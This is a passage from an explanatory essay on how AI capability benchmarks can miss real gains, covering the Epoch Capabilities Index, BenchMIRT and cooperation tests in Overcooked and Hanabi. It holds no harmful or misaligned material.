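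A test can also be too hard to show progress. In one of the new judgement tasks, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs good enough to use. If only usable designs count, every model scores zero. The improvement shows up only on the researchers' finer rating scale, where every model from a year earlier was "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar".

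### Detecting a gain through related abilities

When a suite has run out of hard tasks, other tests can still provide evidence about an agent. If abilities tend to rise together, a higher score on a test of one ability can be evidence of a gain in another that nobody tested.

How well this works depends on the correlation between the two abilities. Suppose evaluators have measured many models on coding and planning, the results follow a normal distribution, and the two abilities have a correlation of *ρ*. A new model is *z* standard deviations above average at coding. The best guess for its planning, and the standard deviation around that guess, are

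$$\rho z \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If the model is 2 standard deviations above average at coding and *ρ* is 0.9, its planning should be about 1.8 standard deviations above average, give or take 0.44. If *ρ* is only 0.5, the estimate is 1.0, give or take 0.87, which leaves a fair chance that the model is no better than average at planning. Both estimates assume that the new model resembles the ones used to estimate the correlation, which is no longer true if a developer changes its training to improve coding alone.

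The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, relies on abilities rising together. It is item response theory with whole benchmarks in place of single items. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows the same curve:

$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a large table of published scores. The table can have gaps because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

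This lets the index continue after any one benchmark saturates. Suppose an old model scores 88 percent on an old benchmark and 50 percent on a new one, and both benchmarks have a discrimination of 1. The new benchmark must be two units harder. A model one unit more capable should score 95 percent on the old benchmark and 73 percent on the new one. The score rises 7 points on the old benchmark and 23 on the new one, but both increases correspond to the same one-unit gain on the index.

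Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November 2026. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-5 has 150 on the same scale. GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached roughly the same score as Fable 5.2.

People already use the index to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam describes the rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, the 80 percent horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. By that rule, Fable 5.2 should manage tasks twice as long as GPT-6 Astra can.

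Naam thinks such extrapolations badly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. He looked at data OpenAI and Google released on work inside the two companies. At 80 percent success, agents handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools) and 9 minutes at Google. The index predicts horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR times its tasks using hired people who are new to the code, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even after allowing for a tenfold difference, the predictions are three or four times too long. A rise in the index is therefore decent evidence that agents have also improved at related work, but a poor guide to how much.

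Epoch AI's own staff found something similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

### What the benchmarks have in common

The case for indirect detection is strongest if benchmarks all measure the same ability. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six accounts of how six benchmarks might be related, using results from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. In the account it adopts, each answer depends on a general ability that all the benchmarks measure and on a second ability specific to its benchmark.

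The researchers measured how reliably scores rise with a model's size, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and got 0.53 for the raw scores and 0.97 for the general ability. But they found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. An index built around the general ability would average such changes together.

*BenchMIRT*, a method that the nonprofit research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, separates abilities at the level of individual questions. It extends item response theory to several abilities at once, so a question can depend on more than one. Ai2 applied it to 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten of safety. The program had no information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure, but it found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning, and repeated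 runs produced the same two.

Most benchmarks measured roughly what their makers intended, but there were exceptions:

- BBQ, a test of social bias that people usually group with safety tests, depended much more on general reasoning. One question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and the model has to keep track of who is who.
- WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Its scores also followed reasoning, but in reverse. The benchmark treats not giving the dangerous answer as the right response, so models that reasoned better scored lower.
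- HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions followed safety, but its questions about reproducing copyrighted text did so much less.

A developer that improved only its model's reasoning could therefore see its bias score rise and its dangerous-knowledge score get worse, and conclude that the model had become fairer and more dangerous. It might be right about the danger, since a model that knows more about weapons is more useful to someone who wants one. But nobody would have recognised that better reasoning had changed both scores, as with the bookkeeping agent that had only learned to open old files.

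### Gains that no index can register

With several abilities, each item *j* has a separate discrimination for each ability *k*. The information a test provides about ability *k*, if the others are known, is

$$I_k = \sum_j a_{jk}^2\, P_j (1-P_j)$$

If no item depends on ability *k*, every *a* in the sum is zero, so the total stays zero however many such items are added. This is worse than saturation, where 1,400 easy items could still measure ability as well as 100 good ones.

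Suppose a developer trains an agent to notice when a client's instructions contradict each other and to ask before going ahead, and nothing else about the agent changes. If every benchmark in an index gives complete and consistent instructions, the agent's scores will stay the same, and so will the index, whatever formula combines them. The index could detect the change only if the training also improved something the benchmarks test. Similarly, researchers have to test agents with partners to learn whether an agent's skill when working alone predicts how well it works with a partner.

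BenchMIRT doesn't solve this problem. It found two dimensions in a collection of benchmarks that Ai2 had chosen for reasoning and safety. It could not have found a third dimension for an ability that none of the 34,000 questions required. It also could not have found one for an ability that all 100 models had to the same degree, because the method works by comparing models that differ.

The training methods behind recent progress make models more likely to improve at some tasks without improving at others. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven the gains in those fields and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Abilities that improved together while models mostly grew in size may improve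 at different rates when developers train them separately.

### Order without distance

Critics accept that these scales can rank models but deny that they measure how far apart the models are. A score of 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test suggests more ability than a score of 4, but it doesn't mean 50 percent more. The distances in the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves can fit the same scores about as well. The units are also arbitrary. An earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 instead of 150.

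Time horizons have the same difficulty. If a horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4 and then 8 over equal periods, progress is speeding up if measured in hours and steady if measured in doublings, and the data fit both descriptions equally well.

METR's change of task suite in January shows that the order of models by time horizon is more robust than the distances between them. METR published old and new estimates for seven models, and the order was the same on both suites. But Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

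The ranking of models by time horizon is more certain than the wide interval around each estimate suggests. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's chart, someone involved in METR's testing replies that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks. All the models take the same tasks, so an unusual selection tends to shift every estimate in the same direction, and the differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals.

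Evaluators need only the order to detect a gain, so the objection matters little for detection. It matters much more for claims about speed. In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR took this to mean about two years' progress in one. That interpretation requires extending the old trend to scores no earlier model had reached, and assuming that a point at those scores represents as much ability as a point lower down. If it represents less, some of the acceleration is an effect of the scale. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

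One way to get meaningful distances is to measure in units that people already use. In July, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1 percent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each percent costs roughly $2,500 in human labour.

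METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from the end of November, measures the gain in working hours. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike a point on the index, that ratio means the same thing anywhere on the scale, but METR has measured it for only one task.

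## Overcooked: a cooperation test that hardly required coordination

The agents in the earlier cases worked alone, so their scores couldn't show how well they would work with a partner. Researchers often study cooperation between agents using a cooking game called Overcooked, usually with small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. For several years, they took low scores with unfamiliar partners as a sign that agents were bad at coordinating. A 2025 experiment at the University of Oxford found that much of the problem was a lack of practice in unfamiliar positions.

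### A kitchen for two

Overcooked is a video game in which players run a restaurant kitchen together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simpler version for research. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a test game lasts 400 steps.

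The game has five kitchens, or layouts:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts each cook closer to different equipment, so the team does best if each takes the jobs that suit its position.
- Coordination Ring makes the cooks travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
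- Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter, and the best method is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around.

Carroll's team wanted a cooperative game because agents had become very strong at competitive ones, such as Go, by playing against copies of themselves. An agent that expects perfect play loses nothing when an opponent makes a mistake, but a partner's mistake hurts them both. As predicted, agents trained with copies of themselves scored well with those copies and much worse with a program that imitated human players. They also tended to do worse with real people, though the difference was smaller. Carroll and colleagues used the score "as a proxy for coordination ability", and many later researchers did the same.

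The game is also easy to watch and understand, and training on it takes less compute than training on Hanabi, a card game that was the main alternative. Researchers still use Overcooked. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which appeared in November, recruited 73 people to play the game with its agents.

### Familiar partners and strangers

In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, which is usually a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate training run. The two runs normally use the same method and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. Suppose runs 1 and 2 each produce a cook for the left position (*L*) and one for the right (*R*). The cross-play score is the average over the two mixed teams, and the gap is how far it falls below the self-play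 score:

$$J_{\text{XP}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(L_1, R_2) + J(L_2, R_1)\right], \qquad \text{gap} = J_{\text{SP}} - J_{\text{XP}}$$

A high self-play score is weak evidence of how well an agent will work with strangers, because in self-play its partner behaves exactly as it did in training. In *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), a newer test based on Overcooked, one model even controls both cooks, so the test measures planning for two players more than understanding of a partner.

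Researchers had good reason to read the gap as a failure of coordination. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) give the example of two players who must pick the same card out of five without talking. One pair may learn always to pick green and another always to pick purple. Each pair gets a perfect score, but a mixed pair fails every time, even though neither player has played badly, because they have learned incompatible conventions. To succeed with a stranger, they would need some way to work out what the stranger will do.

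Different seeds are a reasonable stand-in for different developers, within limits. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) compared agents from 11 implementations of the same basic training method. The agents did about as well with partners from other implementations as with partners from their own.

### The Button Game

An agent can also fail with a stranger because the stranger's play leads to a situation the agent has never practised. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a guessing game that requires no agreement between the players.

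Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which are numbered from 0. This lights one of a row of bulbs. If she presses button *a*, the bulb that lights up is

$$\text{bulb} = 2a + p$$

where *p* is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. Both players get 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Even-numbered bulbs always mean a cat and odd-numbered bulbs always mean a dog, so it doesn't matter which button Alice presses.

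Suppose Alice always presses button 3 in training. Bob only sees bulbs 6 and 7, and he learns to answer "cat" to one and "dog" to the other. If he is then paired with an Alice from another run who always presses button 5, she lights bulb 10 or 11, and Bob hasn't learned how to respond to either. When Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other pairs. They also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He had seen all the bulbs, and he got a perfect score with every Alice.

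A Bob who knows two bulbs and a Bob who knows them all both score 10 in self-play. Cross-play can distinguish them, but anyone who interprets the gap in scores as a failure to coordinate will credit the better Bob with a skill that the game doesn't require. The bookkeeping firm made the same kind of mistake with file formats.

### Practising from unfamiliar positions

The Button Game shows only that a gap can arise this way. To test whether one does in Overcooked, the Oxford team trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more with different starting positions.

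The second group trained in ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent played some games with every other agent in the group, and the researchers saved every tenth position from these games. Each agent then resumed training with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved position. The agents did not learn from the mixed games, so they still never trained with other agents. Both groups had the same total amount of training.

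The researchers then tested every pairing within each group for 500 games.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |
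| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |

The first two layouts had almost no gap to explain. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other most obviously, varied starting positions removed 87 percent of the gap. Some ordinary pairs in that layout failed to deliver a single soup in an average game, but none of the pairs in the second group failed completely.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from poor coverage of the game's possible positions, and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method. They accept that it can still be a hard test with partners of widely varying skill, including people.

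### The gaps that remained

Their conclusion fits Forced Coordination well but is harder to defend for the other two layouts. Varied starts removed 58 percent of the gap in Counter Circuit and only 40 percent in Coordination Ring.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores understates how much the agents improved, because their self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score more than doubled, from 96 to 198. The agents did almost as well with unfamiliar partners as ordinary agents did with their own partners (214). But some agents also found a faster way to work, worth about 300 points in self-play, which kept the gap large.

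Differences in speed probably don't explain all of the remaining gap between self-play and cross-play scores. If six of the ten agents could earn 300 points and any team with one of the four slower agents earned 215, the average would be 266 in self-play and 243 in cross-play, a gap of 23. The actual gap was 71, so some agents may well have had incompatible habits, such as going around the ring in opposite directions.

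The experiment also gave the second group an advantage it wouldn't have had with true strangers. The saved positions came from games among the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had practised getting out of the situations its test partners would put it in. Sharing a pool of positions may also have pushed the agents towards similar habits. The researchers could have checked this by pairing them with agents from outside the group.

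Later work suggests the large gap in Coordination Ring was avoidable. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained agents alongside partners that lost points for approaching certain positions and so had to find other ways to work. Their agents scored 333 in self-play and 316 in cross-play in Coordination Ring, but still had a gap of 78 in Counter Circuit. The method varies both the partners and the positions, so we can't tell from its success which mattered.

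The results from Kang and colleagues also give two reasons to be careful with the gap as a measure. First, it evidently depends a great deal on details of the training. Ordinary self-play agents in Coordination Ring had a gap of 246 in this study, twice as large as in the Oxford one, and in Cramped Room they had a gap of 66 where the Oxford agents had 2. Second, an agent can have a small gap because it does badly with every partner. Two cooks who never moved would have no gap, and one method that Kang and colleagues tested in Forced Coordination scored only 38 in self-play and 43 in cross-play.

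### Improvements that the average score missed

Four years before the Oxford experiment, Knott, Carroll and colleagues also varied starting positions, with a different result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), they started training games from positions that had come up when two people played together. The agents got better at handling unusual situations, but their average score stayed the same or fell.

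The researchers noticed the improvement because they had borrowed unit tests from software engineering. A unit test checks whether a program does the right thing in one specific case. They wrote tests for ten types of situation in which the right action is obvious to a person, and ran each test 50 times. Some tested how an agent copes with an odd position, such as holding an object it doesn't need. Others tested whether the agent responds to what its partner is doing, such as by getting out of the way when the partner is carrying a soup and insists on coming through. In the last group, the agent had to notice over time that its partner was standing still or acting at random, and take over the partner's work.

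For comparison, they computed an average score with 20 simulated partners that the agents hadn't trained with. Ten imitated human players and ten were planning programs with human-like weaknesses. Varied starts improved test results in all but one combination of test type and training partner, but the average score showed no benefit. A developer who looked only at that score might have dropped the method.

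Conversely, training with a mixture of the two kinds of partner gave a higher average score than training only with imitators of people, but the unit test results stayed about the same. The score probably rose because the 20 test partners were a mixture of the same two kinds.

No trained agent passed more than 65 percent of the unit tests. The tests were possible to pass, since a planning program the researchers wrote by hand passed 86 percent of those on unusual positions and 95 percent of those on partners. It also passed 75 percent of the tests that were supposed to require memory, even though it had almost none, so those tests evidently measured something else as well.

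Knott and colleagues left situations with several reasonable actions out of their unit tests, because they couldn't say which action should pass. If both cooks are empty-handed, for example, either could fetch the dish. Conventions matter most in these situations, so the tests are better at detecting robustness than skill in coordination.

### What is left to work out about a partner

The original game gives an agent little reason to think about what its partner knows. Both cooks see the whole kitchen at all times, including where the other is and what it is carrying, and they have the same goal. As *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) notes, the five original layouts have only onions and one fixed recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go.

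In principle, each cook can work out the best plan for both of them from the current position and carry out its own half. If the partner does something else, the cook can make a new plan. Gessler and colleagues point out that two such cooks will fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately, as when both step into the same square. Because there is nothing hidden to infer, an agent could become much better at inferring a partner's knowledge or beliefs and its score might not change, while one that had merely practised from more positions could score far higher.

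Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how much one cook knows that is relevant to the other's actions. Write *K* for everything a cook has seen and done, and *A* for its next action. The measure is a conditional mutual information,

$$I(K_1; A_2 \mid K_2)$$

which is the average amount that the first cook's knowledge adds to a prediction of the second cook's action, for someone who already has the second cook's knowledge. If both cooks have seen the same things, it should be close to zero. The researchers found a value above the level expected from chance in only one of the five original layouts. In OvercookedV2, a version of the game with hidden information, they found it in nine of eleven.

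The audit also compared agents with and without memory, and memory brought no reliable gain in either version. This doesn't prove that memory is useless in these games, because the standard training methods may have failed to use it. Memory brought no reliable gain in Hanabi either, where players have to remember hints. The audit describes what ordinary agents learn to do, and a better agent might use information that they ignore.

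When the whole kitchen is visible, an agent has little to learn about what its partner knows, but results from language models show that it can still benefit from predicting what its partner will do. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), agents that reasoned about their partner's next move finished their Overcooked tasks in an average time of 56.0, compared with 64.6 for agents that didn't, though the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 and 27. *ToM2Vec* (2026) reports that training a small language model to represent its partner's thinking raised its average Overcooked score by 12 points, and by 17.3 points when it played with GPT-5.4, a partner it hadn't trained with. The comparison is with the untrained model, so some of the gain may come from ordinary practice, but the method also did better than telling agents to consider their partner's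 intentions.

Even when reasoning does help, the score may not show how. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) compared two language-model agents in similar kitchens. In an open layout, the agents recognised what their partner was doing with nearly equal accuracy (79 and 78 percent). One dropped its current task whenever the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations. When the agents had read their partner correctly, this agent chose an unsuitable action 20 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the other. The more responsive agent's score was roughly double the other's or higher with two groups of partners, and slightly lower with a third.

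The same researchers also tried simpler rules for when an agent should make a new plan. With one group of partners, an agent that replanned 169 times per game scored 1,510, while the researchers' own agent replanned twice and scored 1,533. A developer who had only the scores would have missed how much less the second agent replanned.

### How OvercookedV2 hides information

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that an agent would have to get information from its partner. In their experiments, each cook sees only two squares in every direction and starts in a random place. There are several ingredients, and the game picks a recipe at random at the start and after each delivery. A sign displays the recipe, but in the layouts designed to test coordination, only one cook can get close enough to read it.

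A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The cook who can't see the sign could ignore its partner, alternate between the two possible dishes and be right half the time, but the penalty reduces that strategy's average score to zero.

The new layouts differ in how the cook who knows the recipe can pass it on. In the Grounded Coordination layouts, it can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, for a small point penalty. Agents that train together avoid the penalty by inventing their own signal, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter, which a stranger won't understand. The Demo Cook layouts have no button, but the cook can show its partner what to make by putting the first ingredient in the pot itself.

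The Test-Time Protocol layouts have neither of these aids. The cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, so they have to establish a convention during the game. Suppose the cook who can see the sign puts a plate on the left of the counter when the recipe is onion soup. The partner doesn't know what this means and guesses onion. If the delivery succeeds, both cooks have evidence that a plate on the left means onion, and they can use the signal from then on. No fixed set of habits can guarantee success with every stranger, because the cooks have to work out the signal as they play.

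### Scores on the new version

The Oxford team tried four training methods on six of these layouts: ordinary self-play, varied starts, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play. Other-Play shuffles the ingredients' identities separately for each cook during training, so the agents can't build conventions on them. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. The table shows what ordinary self-play agents scored with their own partners, then what each method scored in cross-play.

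| Layout | Self-play score, ordinary agents | Ordinary, cross-play | Varied starts, cross-play | Other-Play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
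| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Ordinary agents lost points with strangers in the first four layouts, often because one cook kept delivering the wrong dish. Agents trained from varied starts scored below zero in all four, although the same training had nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. No method came close to the self-play scores in these four layouts. This is good evidence that they require something that training from more starting positions doesn't provide.

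Demo Cook Simple is an exception. Varied starts raised its cross-play score from 36 to 112 and cut the gap from 138 to 54. The layout has something in common with the Button Game, since an ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe whatever conventions the cooks have learned. An agent that has seen enough positions can learn to infer the recipe from that ingredient. Evaluators who use only this layout could again mistake better coverage for better coordination.

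Benintendi and colleagues used this same layout in October 2026. Their version of Other-Play scored 117 in cross-play, compared with 47 in the Oxford study, although the method for dealing with partners was the same. They attribute the gain to a change in how the agent sees the kitchen. The Oxford agents saw their surroundings as part of a map of the whole room, and developed habits tied to particular places on it. The newer agents see only a small picture centred on themselves.

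Their own method lets each agent see which objects its partner is paying attention to, much as people follow each other's gaze. It scored 143 in self-play and 132 in cross-play, the highest cross-play score in their comparison. Its 15-point lead over Other-Play has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The method also gives agents information about their partners that the original game doesn't provide. The researchers left the other layouts for later work, including those where cooks have to invent a signal as they play.

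## Hanabi: scoring the reasoning as well as the play

In OvercookedV2, an agent sometimes has to find out something that only its partner knows. Players of the card game Hanabi have to do this constantly, because they can see everyone's cards except their own. But a good score doesn't show whether an agent worked out what its partner meant or followed a fixed code. So some researchers have asked agents to write down what they think their partners mean, and scored the answers.

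### How the game works

Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5, which makes 50 cards in all. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which means naming a colour or a number and pointing out every card of that kind in one teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight tokens.
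- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it isn't the next one in its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Each card on the stacks earns a point, so a perfect score is 25. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need, so a good hint has to convey more than it literally states.

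Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a test for AI because people seem to play it using theory of mind, reasoning about what others know, believe or intend. Even beginners will play a card they can't fully identify, because they assume a teammate mentioned it for a reason. Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ana tells Cai that he has a 2. It is a red 2, which nobody can play until the red 1 has been played. Ben, whose turn comes before Cai's, can see the card and wonders why Ana would lead Cai into a mistake. He concludes that he must be holding the red 1 and plays his newest card. Cai then plays the 2, so the team scores two points from one hint.

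### Two explanations for one move

Suppose nobody has played a red card yet, and Ben's leftmost card is a red 1, his only red card. Ana gives him the hint "red".

Ben might reason about Ana's intentions. She could have used the token for something else, and a single red card is worth mentioning now only if he can play it, so he concludes that it must be the 1 and plays it.

Alternatively, Ana and Ben might have trained together and developed a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use the hint "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. If Ana and Ben use "red" this way, Ben plays his leftmost card without considering why Ana chose that hint. He makes the same move and earns the same point, and the game record is identical.

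If the red 1 were third from the left and a stranger gave the hint, the Ben who reasons would play the third card, but the Ben with the code would play the leftmost one and might lose a life. Bard and colleagues found that learning agents that scored at least 20 with their own partners did far worse in cross-play, where some pairs scored almost nothing.

Codes can work extremely well among players who share them. HatBot, a hand-written program for five players, assigns each teammate a number from 0 to 7, which stands for playing or discarding one of that teammate's four cards. The player giving the hint adds up the four numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8:

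$$h = (r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4) \bmod 8$$

There are eight kinds of hint (colour or number, to any of four teammates), so a player can communicate *h* by choosing which kind to give. Each teammate works out the numbers for the other three hands and subtracts them from *h*, modulo 8, to find its own, so all four learn what to do from a single hint. If the numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6, the total is 14 and *h* is 6, the remainder after dividing by 8. The second teammate sees that the other numbers add up to 9 and works out that its own is 5, because 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 6.

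HatBot averaged 22.56 points. WTFWThat, a program that uses a similar code to communicate the cards, averaged 24.89 with five players and scored perfectly in 91.5 percent of games. The best learning agent in the same comparison averaged 16.80. An agent can therefore score almost perfectly without inferring anyone's intentions, and one that already uses such a code can barely raise its score by understanding its teammates better.

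Reasoning about beliefs can still help. The best two-player score in the comparison, 23.92, came from a learning agent that tracks what each action reveals about the cards. But nobody could tell from the scores alone that this agent and WTFWThat play so differently.

### Asking players for their reasons

A language model can be asked why it made a move. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, collected three kinds of statement during five-player games:

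- The player giving a hint explains the reason for it.
- The same player predicts how the teammate will interpret it.
- The teammate who receives the hint writes down why they think the player gave it.

After the game, another language model compares the statements and scores them from 0 to 10. The first-order score measures how well the teammate's interpretation matches the hint-giver's stated reason. The second-order score measures how well the prediction matches the teammate's interpretation.

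The researchers tested 14 models, nine ordinary and five reasoning, in 30 to 50 games each. The table shows six of them, with all scores converted to a scale of 100, so four points of game score equal one card.

| Model | Game score | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.1 | 72.5 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
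| Qwen3-30B | 19.6 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |

The first two rows show a gain that the game score missed. The larger Llama-3.1 model was much better at predicting how its teammates would interpret a hint, but it scored only about a sixth of a card more per game, a difference luck could easily explain.

Llama-3.3-70B explained hints better than Qwen3-30B by both measures but earned little more than a third as many points, so understanding a teammate evidently isn't enough to play well. Llama was probably losing its lives early, since its games averaged 17 turns, too few to run out of cards.

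Across all 14 models, game score correlated at 0.76 with the first-order score and at 0.58 with the second-order score. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will interpret yours, and they recommend that developers concentrate on the first skill.

The data are too limited to support that advice. Calculating both correlations from the published averages gives the same values, so each is based on only 14 points. The 95 percent confidence intervals are about 0.39 to 0.92 for the first-order score and 0.07 to 0.85 for the second-order score, and the difference between the correlations isn't significant on a standard test. More capable models may also be better at both playing and explaining without one causing the other.

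It is also unclear how much of the first-order score reflects inference. The teams apparently consisted of copies of the same model, which are likely to share habits. If Ana and Ben both wrote "red means play your leftmost card", the judge would give full marks even if their answers matched only because they shared a private code.

Asking for the statements probably also changed how the models played. Under the prompt, a player who receives a hint must explain it and then base its decision on that explanation. The game scores therefore measure how well the models play with this prompting, which may be better or worse than they would play without it.

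### How much of the score is bookkeeping

DeepSeek-R1 had the best game score of the 14 models, but its 30 out of 100 equals only 7.5 cards. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 14.2 cards in two-player games with a simple prompt, while an earlier benchmark had reported 6. The LLM-Hanabi prompt may have lowered its players' scores, because it specifies the number in a hint as an integer from 0 to 4, although the cards are numbered 1 to 5.

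Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models with different amounts of help. In one version, the game software listed every colour and number that each card could still be, and the prompt included general strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. Compared with a minimal prompt, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 2.9 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 4.1. The best models averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players.

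In another version, the models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn on what everyone knew. Average scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini. A Hanabi score therefore depends partly on memory and bookkeeping. A model could score higher by improving at these without understanding its partners any better. It could also come to understand them better but score no higher because it forgot which cards they had already been told about.

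Testing an agent on another cooperative task can help show whether a gain is specific to Hanabi. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on moves that a language-model judge had rated, which raised its Hanabi score by 7.5 points. They then tested it on a game in which ten agents each choose a number, without seeing the others' choices, and try to make the total match a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. The model won 61 percent of games before training and 73 percent after, and a repeat gave nearly the same result. This suggests that the model learned something useful for cooperation in general, though it also became slightly better at following instructions, which may have helped.

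### Reasoning that nobody can read

An agent can represent its view of a partner without putting it into words. *ToM2Vec* trains a small model to generate ten sets of numbers before it writes anything. During training, the model learns to match these numbers to its partner's internal state while the partner thinks about its next move. In a real game the agent can't see its partner's thoughts, so it generates the numbers as a guess and then decides what to do. The method also improved scores in Overcooked.

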